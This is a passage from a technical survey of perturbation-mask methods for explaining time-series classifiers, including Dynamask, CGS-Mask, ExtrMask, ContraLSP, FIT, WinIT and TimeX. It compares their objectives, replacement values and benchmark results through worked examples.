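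The area matters most when inputs are redundant. In the four-point example from the previous section, suppose the score is 0.9 if at least one of points 2 and 3 is kept, and 0.1 if both are removed. A preservation mask that keeps one point can keep either of them. If it has to keep two points, five of the six possible pairs give a score of 0.9, and four of those five include an irrelevant point. A deletion mask has to remove both points 2 and 3 to lower the score, so if it can remove only one point, which one it removes is arbitrary.

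The results are reversed if the classifier needs both points:

| Classifier's rule | Smallest preservation mask keeps | Smallest deletion mask removes |
|---|---|---|
| Point 2 or 3 is enough | Either one | Both |
| Both points are needed | Both | Either one |

Dynamask's deletion version maximises the prediction error caused by replacing the selected inputs. The importance map is then one minus the mask, so the replaced inputs appear as important.

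Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid objective, which maximises the score of the kept region minus the score of everything else. In the four-point example, it selects both points under either rule, because keeping them gives a score of 0.9 and removing them gives 0.1. This removes the arbitrary choice, but the map no longer shows whether the points are redundant or jointly necessary. Fitting separate preservation and deletion masks would show the difference, but would take twice the computation. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) also combines sufficiency and necessity when learning masks for time series.

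### Information and entropy of a mask

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose two measures for any map with values between 0 and 1. The first, mask information, measures how much importance the map assigns to a set of inputs. The second, mask entropy, measures how undecided the map is about them:

information = −Σ ln(1 − m)

entropy = −Σ [m × ln m + (1 − m) × ln(1 − m)]

They illustrate the difference with two sets of ten inputs:

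| | Three values of 0.9, seven of 0 | Ten values of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Entropy | 0.98 | 6.93 |

Both sets contain the same information, but the first is easier to read and has lower entropy because it clearly identifies three inputs, while the second gives ten inputs the same ambiguous score.

Neither formula involves the classifier, so a map that assigns 0.9 to three random inputs has the same information and entropy as one that assigns 0.9 to the three decisive inputs. The area term also pushes Dynamask's values towards 0 and 1, so low entropy is mostly a sign that the optimisation worked. Information is very sensitive to small differences near 1. Raising a value from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles its contribution, and a single value of exactly 1 makes the total information infinite.

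### The white-box tests

To test Dynamask on a problem where the relevant inputs are known, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the classifier with a simple formula, which they call a white box. The input has 50 signals and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. At each relevant time step, the formula adds the squares of the relevant signals, and at all other times it returns zero. In the "rare feature" test, 5 signals are relevant at half of the time steps, and in the "rare time" test, half of the signals are relevant at 5 time steps. In both tests, about 125 values, or 5 percent, are relevant.

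The area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR) average a map's precision and recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that are above it. All methods had an AUP of at least 0.99. Dynamask's AUR was 0.58 for rare features and 0.68 for rare times. Feature occlusion, feature permutation, integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling (which averages an input's effect over many random orders of adding inputs) had AURs between 0.14 and 0.16.

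The gap in AUR overstates the difference between the methods. An input with a score of 0.3 is above 30 percent of the thresholds, so AUR is the average score of the relevant inputs. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients scores each relevant input as its square and each irrelevant input as zero, exactly as in the formula. Rescaling then divides all scores by the largest one. For 125 normally distributed values, the average square is roughly an eighth of the largest square, which is close to integrated gradients' AUR of 0.14. Changing its top 125 scores to 1 and the rest to 0 would raise its AUR to 1.00 without changing the ranking.

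Dynamask's values were almost all near 0 or 1, so its AUR of 0.58 means its masks kept roughly 58 percent of the relevant inputs. The relevant inputs they missed probably had small squares and little effect on the output. The test therefore shows that Dynamask's maps have stronger contrast than the alternatives, but not that they identify relevant inputs better.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also limited the search to mask areas of at most 5 percent, the true share of important inputs. They justify this limit by observing that the prediction error stops falling near 5 percent. A user with real data could look for the same plateau, but it may be less clear when many inputs have small effects.

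### The hidden-state benchmark

The white-box formula involves no training. For a test with a trained network, Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted an artificial dataset by Tonekaboni and colleagues, which many later papers have also used. Each series has three signals and 200 time steps. At every step, the process that generates the data is in one of two hidden states, which determine the average values of the signals:

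| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal that sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Signal 2 |
| State B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.5 | Signal 3 |

The label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the value of the decisive signal. Crabbé and van der Schaar generated 1,000 series, trained a recurrent network (which reads a series step by step) on 800 of them, and fitted masks to the remaining 200.

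Tonekaboni and colleagues counted the decisive signal as important only when the state changed, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar counted it at every time step, which makes exactly one third of all inputs important. Scores based on these two definitions are not comparable.

The answer key also describes how the labels arose, which may differ from how the network predicts them. The state is not an input, so the network has to infer it from the signals. For example, a high value of signal 2 suggests state A, so signal 2 can affect the prediction even when signal 3 sets the label. A faithful map would then include inputs that the benchmark counts as wrong.

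Both papers print a table of transition probabilities with two identical rows. If the table is accurate, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and the process is in state B 90 percent of the time. A map that always highlighted signal 3 would then be correct at 90 percent of time steps, even though it used no information about the network. However, Tonekaboni and colleagues describe transition probabilities that change over time, so the data may differ from the printed table.

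### CGS-Mask: evolving strips without gradients

*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) searches for a mask using only the classifier's outputs. Each mask is a set of strips, and each strip hides one signal from a given starting time for a given number of consecutive time steps. Every input is either fully kept or fully replaced. For the hospital data, a mask has 35 strips of two to six hours each, which together cover 149 readings, a tenth of the record.

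The method uses a deletion objective. A mask's fitness is the prediction error after replacing the readings in its strips, so a larger change in the output means a fitter mask. The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining and altering them. It starts with 100 random masks on a 10 × 10 grid. In each generation, the program calculates every mask's fitness and usually applies one of three operations:

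- Crossover, with a probability of 70 to 75 percent, combines a mask with one of its eight neighbours on the grid. The neighbour must be at least as fit, and the new mask inherits each strip from one of the two parents, more often from the fitter one.
- Mutation, with a probability of 10 percent, replaces a strip with a new random one.
- Translation, also with a probability of 10 percent, shifts a strip in time. This helps when a strip covers the right signal but starts a few hours too early or too late.

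The program returns the fittest mask after 100 to 500 generations. Restricting crossover to neighbours slows the spread of any one solution through the population, which leaves more time to explore alternatives. In the hospital test, the best fitness rose from 0.003 to 0.125 and stopped improving after about 90 generations. This suggests the search had settled, though possibly not on the best mask.

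In the white-box tests, CGS-Mask reached an AUR of 0.81 for rare features and 0.82 for rare times, while Dynamask, as run by Lu and colleagues, reached 0.58 and 0.63. AUP was again close to 1 for both. Because CGS-Mask's masks are binary, its AUR values mean that it found about four fifths of the relevant inputs. With strips of length one, it still reached 0.75 and 0.76, so longer strips account for less than half of its improvement over Dynamask.

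The strips made the masks more continuous, but their settings nearly matched the correct answer. In the rare-time test, 25 signals were relevant for five steps each, and Lu and colleagues used 25 strips of three to five steps. They report that adding more strips did not noticeably improve the fitness in the rare-feature test, but a user with real data would have to find suitable settings by trial and error. On four real datasets, replacing the values CGS-Mask selected changed the output more than replacing those selected by any other method, but CGS-Mask's search maximises this change.

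Lu and colleagues also asked 254 people aged 5 to 83 to rank maps from six methods by how well they helped distinguish important from unimportant regions. About two thirds ranked CGS-Mask first. In a separate survey of 54 people with medical backgrounds, 42.6 percent preferred CGS-Mask, the largest share for any method.

In a timed task, participants had to find the most important of four signals over ten time steps, defined as the one with the highest total score. With a binary map, 85 percent answered correctly and the average time was 6 seconds, compared with 41 percent and 19 seconds with numerical maps. This is unsurprising, since counting ones is easier than adding decimals. Neither the ranking nor the timed task tested whether the maps were faithful to a classifier. A binary map also hides the difference between a decisive reading and one that was only just selected.

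### DEMUX: explaining one class against the others

The parts of a series that preserve a prediction don't always explain why the classifier preferred one class to another. Suppose a network sorts heartbeats into heart attack, cardiac arrest and normal. Part of the curve may be necessary for recognising any heartbeat, and a map for "heart attack" would highlight that part even though it doesn't distinguish the three classes.

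*Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with DEMUX, a gradient-based method for series with a single signal. DEMUX fits maps for all classes together and lowers the importance of time steps that also matter for other classes, especially classes with a high predicted probability. Four other loss terms preserve the predicted class probabilities, find evidence for the remaining classes, keep the maps small and smooth them over time. The replacement values come from groups of real series similar or dissimilar to the input. To stabilise the result, DEMUX averages at least ten of the last maps that preserved the predicted class.

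Doddaiah and colleagues compared DEMUX with nine methods on five datasets, using insertion score minus deletion score as the main measure. With a fully connected network, DEMUX scored best on three datasets and tied on a fourth with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. With a recurrent network, it scored best on four, but on the fifth, Trace, it scored 0.25 while SHAP scored 0.92.

DEMUX's maps for different classes overlapped little, but Dynamask's overlapped even less in six of the ten comparisons, often with a much lower main score. Very small maps rarely overlap, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a map has captured the difference between classes.

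### Which method to use, and what it costs

A preservation mask suits a doctor who wants a short summary of the evidence supporting the prediction. A deletion mask is better for finding all redundant evidence, for example when an engineer wants to know whether the network could still use the same information from elsewhere after a faulty sensor is removed. DEMUX is an option for explaining why the network chose one class over a similar one, if the data has only one signal.

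The choice between Dynamask and CGS-Mask depends first on access to the model. Dynamask needs gradients, while CGS-Mask also works with decision trees and online services. Both can require many runs of the classifier:

| Method and test | Classifier runs per explanation | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask, hospital data, one area | 1,000, with gradients | 3.6 seconds |
| Dynamask, hidden-state benchmark, 11 areas | 11,000, with gradients | 49.8 seconds |
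| CGS-Mask, hospital data | About 10,000 | 5.3 seconds |
| CGS-Mask, white-box tests | About 50,000 | 20 to 24 seconds |

The times were measured on different computers, so comparing the number of runs is more reliable. CGS-Mask could be expensive if the classifier is an online service that charges for each query, and a slow classifier would lengthen both searches.

Fitted masks also have an advantage in some of the tests researchers use to compare explanations. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes methods like Dynamask as "near-oracles on fidelity metrics by construction", because they optimise each mask directly against the model's output. A good score on such a test shows that the search for a mask succeeded, but the mask may still exploit unnatural inputs, as Fong and Vedaldi's did in the photograph of the pole.

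Finally, every new input requires a new search. At 3.6 seconds each, explaining the predictions for 10,000 patients would take Dynamask about ten hours.

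## Choosing or learning the values that replace hidden inputs

Every mask needs something to put in place of the readings it hides, and the choice can decide what the map highlights. Suppose a patient's heart rate has stayed near 130 for two days and the network puts the risk of death at 0.80. We hide the last six hours of heart rate in four different ways:

| Replacement | Heart rate | Predicted risk |
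|---|---|---|
| The patient's own average | 129 | 0.80 |
| The average of all patients | 85 | 0.55 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.92 |
| A value inferred from the pulse, which stays visible | 130 | 0.80 |

The heart rate looks irrelevant in the first and last rows and important in the second, although the patient and the network are the same. The first row compares the last six hours with the patient's earlier hours. The second compares this patient with a typical one, and the last shows whether the heart rate adds any information beyond the pulse. The third row is hard to interpret because no patient in the training data had a heart rate of zero.

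A poorly chosen replacement value can make an unimportant input look important. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) illustrates this with a series of regular spikes that ends in a larger one. Replacing a regular spike with a blur or an average flattens it and leaves an unusual gap. If the prediction changes, that spike looks important, though probably only the last one matters. Replacing the spike with another regular spike would leave the prediction unchanged.

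The example assumes that the classifier's output does not depend on the regular spikes. If the classifier counts them, as a network that classifies heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram might, every spike contributes to the output. Replacing a spike with a copy then hides a real dependence that flattening the spike would reveal.

### Fixed values and values from other recordings

| Replacement | What it assumes | When it misleads |
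|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is a neutral value | The signal never reaches zero, or zero stands for a missing reading |
| Average of the same series | The patient's usual level carries no information | The signal hardly changes |
| Average of the training set | A typical case is neutral | The signal has no middle value, or its shape matters |
| Random noise | Values need not fit their neighbours | The classifier reacts to the jumps |
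| Another recording | The other recording is a fair comparison | The two differ in timing |
| Generated values | The generator knows what is realistic | The generator restores what the mask hid |

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes an all-zero series as the default choice in most explanation frameworks. Zero is often reasonable in standardised data, where it is the training-set average, but it can be extreme in other data. Mimic's rescaled data never reaches zero. By Wang and Cook's formula, a zero there corresponds to one unit below the signal's minimum, in the signal's original unit. If the rescaling treats each signal separately, hiding a heart rate in data that runs from 40 to 200 is the same as setting it to 39, and hiding a blood pH in data that runs from 6.8 to 7.8 is the same as setting it to 5.8, far outside the range the classifier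 was trained on. Recording a signal in a different unit would therefore change the explanation.

Sometimes zero is familiar to the classifier but already has a meaning, such as marking a missing value. In *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) used a dataset of insect wingbeats in which 57 percent of the values were missing, and filled the gaps with zeros before training. Their classifier handled zeros better than generated values on this dataset, presumably because it had seen so many zeros in training.

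Gradient methods face the same difficulty. Integrated gradients with a zero reference shrinks the whole series step by step, and *TIMING* (2025) points out that the intermediate series may be unlike anything in the training data. It therefore keeps some segments at their real values along the way.

Replacing a hidden input with the average of its own series over time changes nothing if the input is constant. A patient's age, gender and ethnicity stay the same in all 48 hours of the hospital record, so a mask that uses this rule can never show that they are important, however much the network relies on them. The training-set average avoids this problem, but for a signal that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a ventilator is on, it gives a value like 0.4 that no patient has.

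A random replacement value may be plausible on its own but not fit the values around it. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared uniform random values with values drawn from each signal's own recorded distribution. On artificial series with spikes, the drawn values gave better maps, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.932 versus 0.894. On the hospital data, the drawn values did no better. Removing the 50 readings ranked highest in their maps lowered the network's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived) by 0.068, compared with 0.095 for uniform values.

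Replacement values can also come from another recording. CELS, which *Info-CELS* (2024) builds on, takes them from the most similar series of a different class. Its map therefore highlights where the two series differ in ways that affect the prediction. This helps explain why the classifier chose one class over another, but if a heartbeat comes slightly later in one series than in the other, the map may highlight the delay. Joining parts of the two recordings can also create jumps that neither had.

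### ExtrMask: learning the replacement along with the mask

Enguehard argues that local averages and blurs, such as Dynamask's, miss patterns that repeat over long periods, and that the right formula for capturing these patterns isn't known in advance. ExtrMask therefore uses a recurrent network to generate a replacement value n for each reading, and n takes the place of r in the mixing formula from the introduction.

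The program fits the mask and the network together, using the classifier's gradients, by minimising

λ₁ × Σm + λ₂ × Σ|n| + prediction error

The first term penalises keeping readings, the second penalises replacement values far from zero, and the third penalises any change in the prediction. ExtrMask has no area term, so the user doesn't choose how many readings to keep, though λ₁ has a similar effect.

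Without the second term, the network could simply copy the input. Take three standardised readings, 0.3, 2.0 and −0.2, and a classifier that uses only the second. All the solutions below preserve the prediction, so only the two penalties differ. Both weights are 1, as in most of Enguehard's experiments:

| Solution | Σm | Σ\|n\| | Cost without second term | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
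| Keep only the second reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hide everything and copy the input | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The second term makes keeping the second reading the best solution. Without it, copying would be best, and the map would show that nothing matters. In Enguehard's test on the hidden-state benchmark from the previous section, lowering λ₂ to 0.1 cut AUR from 0.75 to 0.08, as one would expect if the network were copying.

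The penalty doesn't rule out copying. If the second reading were 0.5 instead of 2.0, copying it would add 0.5 to the loss and keeping it would add 1, so the mask would hide a reading that the classifier uses. This may rarely happen in practice, since raising λ₂ to 10 did not improve AUR on the benchmark.

The penalty also discourages the network from redrawing the regular spikes in the example. Suppose a spike stands three standard deviations above an average of zero, and flattening it changes the prediction. Redrawing it would incur a penalty of 3 and keeping it a penalty of only 1, so the solution with the lower penalty is to keep the spike and mark it as important. If flattening the spike doesn't change the prediction, drawing a new one adds to the penalty without any benefit.

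On the hidden-state benchmark, ExtrMask reached an AUP of 0.885 and an AUR of 0.781, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. Integrated gradients had a higher AUP, 0.918, but an AUR of only 0.454. Enguehard notes that some of these results differ from Crabbé and van der Schaar's because of errors in the original Dynamask code.

### Where ExtrMask's gain comes from

Enguehard also tried a deletion version of ExtrMask. On the hidden-state benchmark, AUP fell from 0.885 to 0.346, while AUR rose from 0.781 to 0.863. The deletion masks were barely more precise than a map that highlights every input, which would have a precision of 0.333 because one third of the inputs in this benchmark count as important.

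This result is only weak evidence against deletion in general. Maximising the prediction error gives the search no clear target, so Enguehard instead pulled the predictions towards those for an input of all zeros. The benchmark has a prediction at each of 200 time steps, and the easiest way to match the all-zero predictions at every step is to replace nearly all of the input. A different target might have produced more selective masks. The deletion version also did worse than the preservation version on the hospital data.

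A second comparison is more revealing. On the hospital data, Enguehard replaced the network's proposals with plain zeros and fitted only the mask. The test then replaced the top-ranked 20 percent of readings with each patient's own average. Lower accuracy and higher cross-entropy mean that the removed readings mattered more:

| Method and replacement during the search | Accuracy after removal | Cross-entropy after removal |
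|---|---|---|
| Dynamask, patient's own average | 0.990 | 0.097 |
| ExtrMask, zeros | 0.981 | 0.116 |
| ExtrMask, network that reads the record in both directions | 0.981 | 0.118 |
| ExtrMask, network that reads only forwards | 0.980 | 0.122 |

For the main results, Enguehard used a two-way network to learn the replacement values, which improved cross-entropy over Dynamask. Using plain zeros instead gave about nine tenths of that improvement, and the remaining difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs. The learned replacements had a slightly clearer advantage when the test itself inserted zeros, with an accuracy of 0.943 compared with 0.951 for plain zeros (lower is better). Dynamask was far behind at 0.975.

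Enguehard's explanation is that a zero in this data means the average patient, while Dynamask used each patient's own average. Many measurements barely change during a stay, so replacing them with the patient's own average removes little information. If this is right, most of the gain comes from using better replacement values rather than from learning them. But ExtrMask also dropped Dynamask's area term, and the simpler objective may have helped the search. Running Dynamask with zeros would show how much each change contributed.

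### ContraLSP: replacements that resemble another group

A replacement value should be realistic but carry no information about the class. In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize ExtrMask on both points, because some of its replacement values stay so close to the original that they may still reveal the class, while others are close to zero and mean little. Their own method, ContraLSP, tries to make each replacement look like a series from a different group. It also needs the classifier's gradients.

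A recurrent network again proposes the replacement values. The program sorts the proposed series into two clusters, and for each series it measures the average distance to similar series in its own cluster and to random series in the other one. The network then minimises

max(0, distance to other cluster − distance to own cluster − 1) + Σ|n|

The aim is to bring the replacement closer to the other cluster than to its own by a margin of 1, but the printed formula subtracts the margin where it should add it. If the replacement is at distance 5 from the other cluster and 3 from its own, the first term is 1. The term already reaches zero at distances of 4 and 3, when the replacement is still closer to its own cluster.

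The clustering uses no class labels, so the other cluster may contain series of the same class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the contrast too weak.

ContraLSP also changes the mask. During the search, it adds random noise to every mask value and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is the probability that the noisy value is above zero. With a noise level of 0.5, the penalty is 0.98 for a mask value of 1 and still 0.84 for a value of 0.5. Lowering a value from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the penalty only slightly, and most values end up near 0 or 1. For each signal, another small network takes the whole time course as input and adjusts how sharply the mask values switch, so that the mask follows trends in the signal and fluctuates less.

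Liu and colleagues tested the method on the hidden-state benchmark and on switch-feature data, in which three signals take turns to determine the label:

| | Hidden-state AUP | Hidden-state AUR | Switch-feature AUP | Switch-feature AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| ExtrMask | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| ContraLSP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ContraLSP without contrastive term | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
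| ContraLSP without trend smoothing | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Removing the contrastive term lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, about as much as they varied between runs. Removing the trend smoothing lowered AUP by 0.13 on the hidden-state data. As with ExtrMask, most of the measurable benefit does not come from the learned replacement. Dynamask's AUP of 0.36 is half of what Enguehard reported for the same benchmark, so how researchers run a rival method can matter more than the differences between the newer methods.

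In the white-box test with rare times, ContraLSP had an AUR of 0.97, ExtrMask 0.88 and Dynamask 0.67. Part of this lead probably comes from the clipping, since AUR is higher when mask values are close to 1. On the hospital data, removing the 20 percent of readings ranked most important gave a cross-entropy of 0.127 for ContraLSP and 0.118 for ExtrMask.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the altered series were from the original data in the rare-time test. The distance was 0.022 for ExtrMask, 0.039 for ContraLSP, 0.052 for zeros and 0.073 for averages. An exact copy of the hidden values would score best on this measure, even though it would hide nothing. Liu and colleagues don't treat the lowest score as evidence that ExtrMask is better, because its replacements derive from the series itself and may still be informative.

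### Generating plausible values

A generative model trained on real recordings can also fill in the hidden parts, and this needs no gradients from the classifier.

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed FIT for networks that update their prediction at every time step. FIT keeps one new reading, generates the other signals' values for that hour, and checks how much of the change in prediction the single reading explains. It measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities p and q by the KL divergence:

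KL(p, q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The score of a reading is

KL(prediction now, prediction one step earlier) − KL(prediction now, prediction with only this reading known)

Suppose the risk of death has just risen from 0.3 to 0.8. The first term is then 0.53 for every signal, and the second depends on the reading:

| Only new reading known | Predicted risk | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
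| Potassium | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.83 | −0.30 |

The heart rate explains nearly all of the rise, potassium explains none of it, and the temperature alone would have indicated a fall. The generator is a recurrent network that learns how the signals vary together. It draws several sets of values consistent with both the patient's past and the reading that FIT keeps, and the program averages the classifier's predictions over these sets.

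On the hidden-state data, where Tonekaboni and colleagues counted only the moments when the state changed, FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.171, and no other method exceeded 0.041. But on the simpler spike data, FIT scored 0.866, while replacing inputs with values drawn at random from each signal's distribution scored 0.932. On the hospital data, removing the 50 readings FIT ranked highest lowered the AUROC for predicting death by 0.133, the largest drop of any method. When the classifier predicted treatments such as ventilation, five of the other methods did better than FIT.

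A realistic generator can also lead to a high importance score for a signal that the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier uses only the pulse, and FIT keeps only the heart rate. The generator has learned that the two are correlated, so it fills in a high pulse. The prediction stays high, so the heart rate gets a high score.

FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) proposed WinIT, which also measures the effect on later predictions. WinIT hides a signal from a given hour up to the time of the prediction, because later readings would otherwise reveal the hidden one. It then hides the signal from one hour later instead, and subtracts the second change in the prediction from the first. If hiding the heart rate from hour 20 to hour 22 changes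 the prediction by 0.5, and hiding it from hour 21 to hour 22 changes it by 0.1, the reading at hour 20 gets a score of 0.4. WinIT averages these scores over a window of predictions, usually ten.

The generator receives only readings from before the hidden stretch, not the other signals during it. It therefore can't infer the heart rate from the current pulse, and it restores less of the hidden information than a generator given all the unhidden readings. However, the classifier may then receive a normal heart rate alongside a pulse of 130, a combination that no real patient has.

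Leung and colleagues tested this on spike data in which the label changes two steps after the spike. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.996 for WinIT, 0.502 for Dynamask and 0.002 for FIT. On the hospital data, removing the 50 top-ranked readings lowered the AUROC by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.073 for FIT. WinIT's window probably explains most of its lead on the delayed spikes, since FIT also uses a generator.

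### Filling gaps from both sides

Meng and colleagues trained a generator to fill in hidden stretches using all the readings before and after them. The generator is a Transformer, a neural network that relates all parts of a sequence to one another. A second network learns to distinguish its output from real recordings, which pushes the generator towards realistic values. A search then looks for the smallest set of readings whose replacement changes the predicted class. The altered series is itself an explanation. For one handwritten 4, which they treated as a time series, it shows which pixels would have to be dark for the classifier to label it a 9.

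To check the generator, Meng and colleagues replaced 20 or 50 percent of the values at random. The classifiers were generally more accurate with generated values than with zeros or noise, which they took as evidence that the generated series were more realistic. The same result would occur if the generator had restored the hidden values. Its training rewards this, because its loss includes the squared distance between the generated and original values.

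Meng and colleagues compared two versions of LIME, one that hid readings with zeros and one that hid them with generated values. They counted how many top-ranked readings they had to replace before the predicted class changed. The version with generated values needed fewer readings on 11 of 20 datasets, and the version with zeros on 9. This is hardly a difference, especially since the count itself used generated values. On the handwritten digits, their own search needed 18 readings while both versions of LIME needed more than 90, so the search appears to have contributed more than the generator.

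In some reported examples, the generator helped the search. When zeros or noise replaced the hidden pixels, the selected pixels were scattered across the empty background of the digits, while with generated values they lay on or near the strokes. The second map looks more sensible, but the network might in fact react to stray marks in the background.

Newer generators, such as diffusion models, would fill the gaps more accurately. Diffusion models create data by gradually removing noise, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) counts them among the best methods for filling in missing values. An explanation method could use them as it uses earlier generators. TimeX++, an explainer trained on many inputs, also generates altered inputs. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026)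 allows changes only where the importance mask permits them.

### When realistic values restore the hidden information

The better a generator predicts the hidden values, the less it hides. Suppose neighbouring hourly readings have a correlation of 0.9, which shrinks by the same factor with every further hour. The table shows how much of a hidden reading's variance the visible readings of the same signal can account for:

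| Hidden reading | Only earlier readings visible | Readings on both sides visible |
|---|---|---|
| A single hour | 81% | 90% |
| The middle of an 11-hour gap | 28% | 44% |

Hiding a single hour and filling it in from both sides removes only a tenth of the variation, so almost any reading looks unimportant. Better generators can't solve this, because the neighbouring readings contain the same information. Hiding longer stretches helps, but it produces a coarser map, as long segments do in random masks. When Enguehard masked the last 12 hours of the hospital record, the network no longer predicted death for any of the patients for whom it had previously predicted it.

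One argument for realistic replacements is that a reading adds little information to the record if the other readings already imply it. However, the network may still use that reading in its calculation. A low score from a method with realistic replacements would therefore be falsely reassuring to an engineer who wants to know whether a faulty heart-rate sensor could mislead the network, because the network might respond strongly to a wrong heart rate even when the pulse is normal.

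### How to choose

The choice of replacement values should depend on the comparison the user wants. The training-set average or values from other patients are suitable for explaining why a patient's risk is higher than usual for the hospital. The patient's own earlier readings, or a generator that sees only the past, are better for explaining why the risk has risen since yesterday. A recording from another class helps explain why the network predicted this class instead of that one. A generator that uses all visible signals shows whether the record would support the same prediction without a given reading.

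The training-set average is a sensible starting point for standardised data. It is easy to compute, and in Enguehard's hospital test it did almost as well as a learned replacement. Before using it, one should check that the classifier was trained on such values and that they don't stand for missing data. Tests that remove the top-ranked inputs also require a choice of replacement values, and *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025) lists zeros and averages among the usual ones.

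If computing time allows, making two maps with different replacement values is more informative than searching for the single best replacement. If heart rate scores high in both maps, it matters whichever replacement is used. If replacing it with the training-set average has a large effect but replacing it with generated values has almost none, the network responds to heart rate, but other readings carry much of the same information.

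## Training one explainer for many inputs

Fitting a mask takes a new search for every patient. The alternative is to train a second neural network, the explainer, on many series. It then outputs a mask for a new series in a single pass. TimeX, on which several later explainers build, comes from Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*. They timed it against Dynamask on two datasets:

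| | Activity sensors (PAM), 534 series | Brain recordings (Epilepsy), 2,300 series |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 102 seconds | 358 seconds |
| TimeX, training | 580 seconds | 247 seconds |
| TimeX, explaining | 1.0 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

Dynamask is faster for a small batch, but at these speeds TimeX makes up for its training time after about 3,100 activity recordings or 1,600 brain recordings.

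A trained explainer should also treat similar inputs alike. When several signals are redundant, it will probably highlight the same one for every patient, whereas masks fitted separately to each patient may highlight different ones. This makes patients easier to compare, but every map leaves out the other signals.

The drawback is that the explainer is a second model, which can itself be wrong. Fitting a mask for one patient at least requires running the classifier on that patient's data. A trained explainer computes the mask from the series alone, so nothing checks the result for a patient unlike those in its training data. It would also keep producing the same maps after the hospital replaced the classifier.

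### TimeX: a mask generator and a copy of the classifier

TimeX needs access to the classifier's internals. It splits the classifier into an encoder, which turns a series into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor, which turns the embedding into class probabilities.

The mask generator is a Transformer that gives every reading a probability of being kept. These probabilities form the importance map. During training, the program draws a binary mask from them, so a reading with a probability of 0.8 stays in about 80 percent of the draws.

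Queen and colleagues require binary masks because partial masking can preserve a prediction for the wrong reason. Suppose a classifier checks only whether the first of two readings is larger. The readings are 10 and 4, and a mask of 0.5 and 0.9, with zeros as replacement values, turns them into 5 and 3.6. The first is still larger, so the prediction stays the same, but the second reading has the higher mask value, which marks it as more important.

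A random draw jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. TimeX therefore uses the drawn 0 or 1 when it runs the network, and the gradient of a smooth approximation when it adjusts the generator. This technique, the straight-through estimator, works in practice, but Queen and colleagues acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

A penalty regulates each probability p:

penalty = p × ln(p / r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

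The user chooses r, usually 0.5:

| Probability of keeping a reading | Penalty with r = 0.5 | Penalty with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

With r = 0.5, the penalty is zero when each reading has a 0.5 probability of being kept, and it is the same for keeping every reading as for hiding every reading. It therefore doesn't favour small masks, but discourages the generator from moving a probability towards 0 or 1 unless this improves the other parts of the loss. A further term penalises jumps between neighbouring probabilities, as in Dynamask.

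Masked series may be out of distribution for the original classifier, so TimeX copies the encoder and trains the copy on masked series. The copy doesn't have to produce the same embeddings as the original. It has to reproduce how similar the original finds any two series, which Queen and colleagues call model behaviour consistency. For three patients, this could look as follows:

| Pair | Similarity in the original, complete series | Similarity in the copy, masked series | Squared difference |
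|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training reduces the squared differences. If the mask hides whatever made A and B alike, their similarity in the copy falls and the loss rises.

Another loss compares the copy's predictions with the original's, and its printed formula also uses pairs of inputs. This loss would be zero even if the copy swapped two classes. For example, if the original gives two patients risks of 0.9 and 0.2 and the copy gives them 0.1 and 0.8, the patients' risks differ by 0.7 in both models. Queen and colleagues write that the copy's predictions should match the original's, so their program may compute something other than the printed formula.

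TimeX also learns landmarks, which are typical embeddings that similar explanations gather around. They are a step from local explanations towards a global one. On heartbeat data, grouping series by their nearest landmark matched the true classes slightly better than a standard clustering method did (0.19 against 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match).
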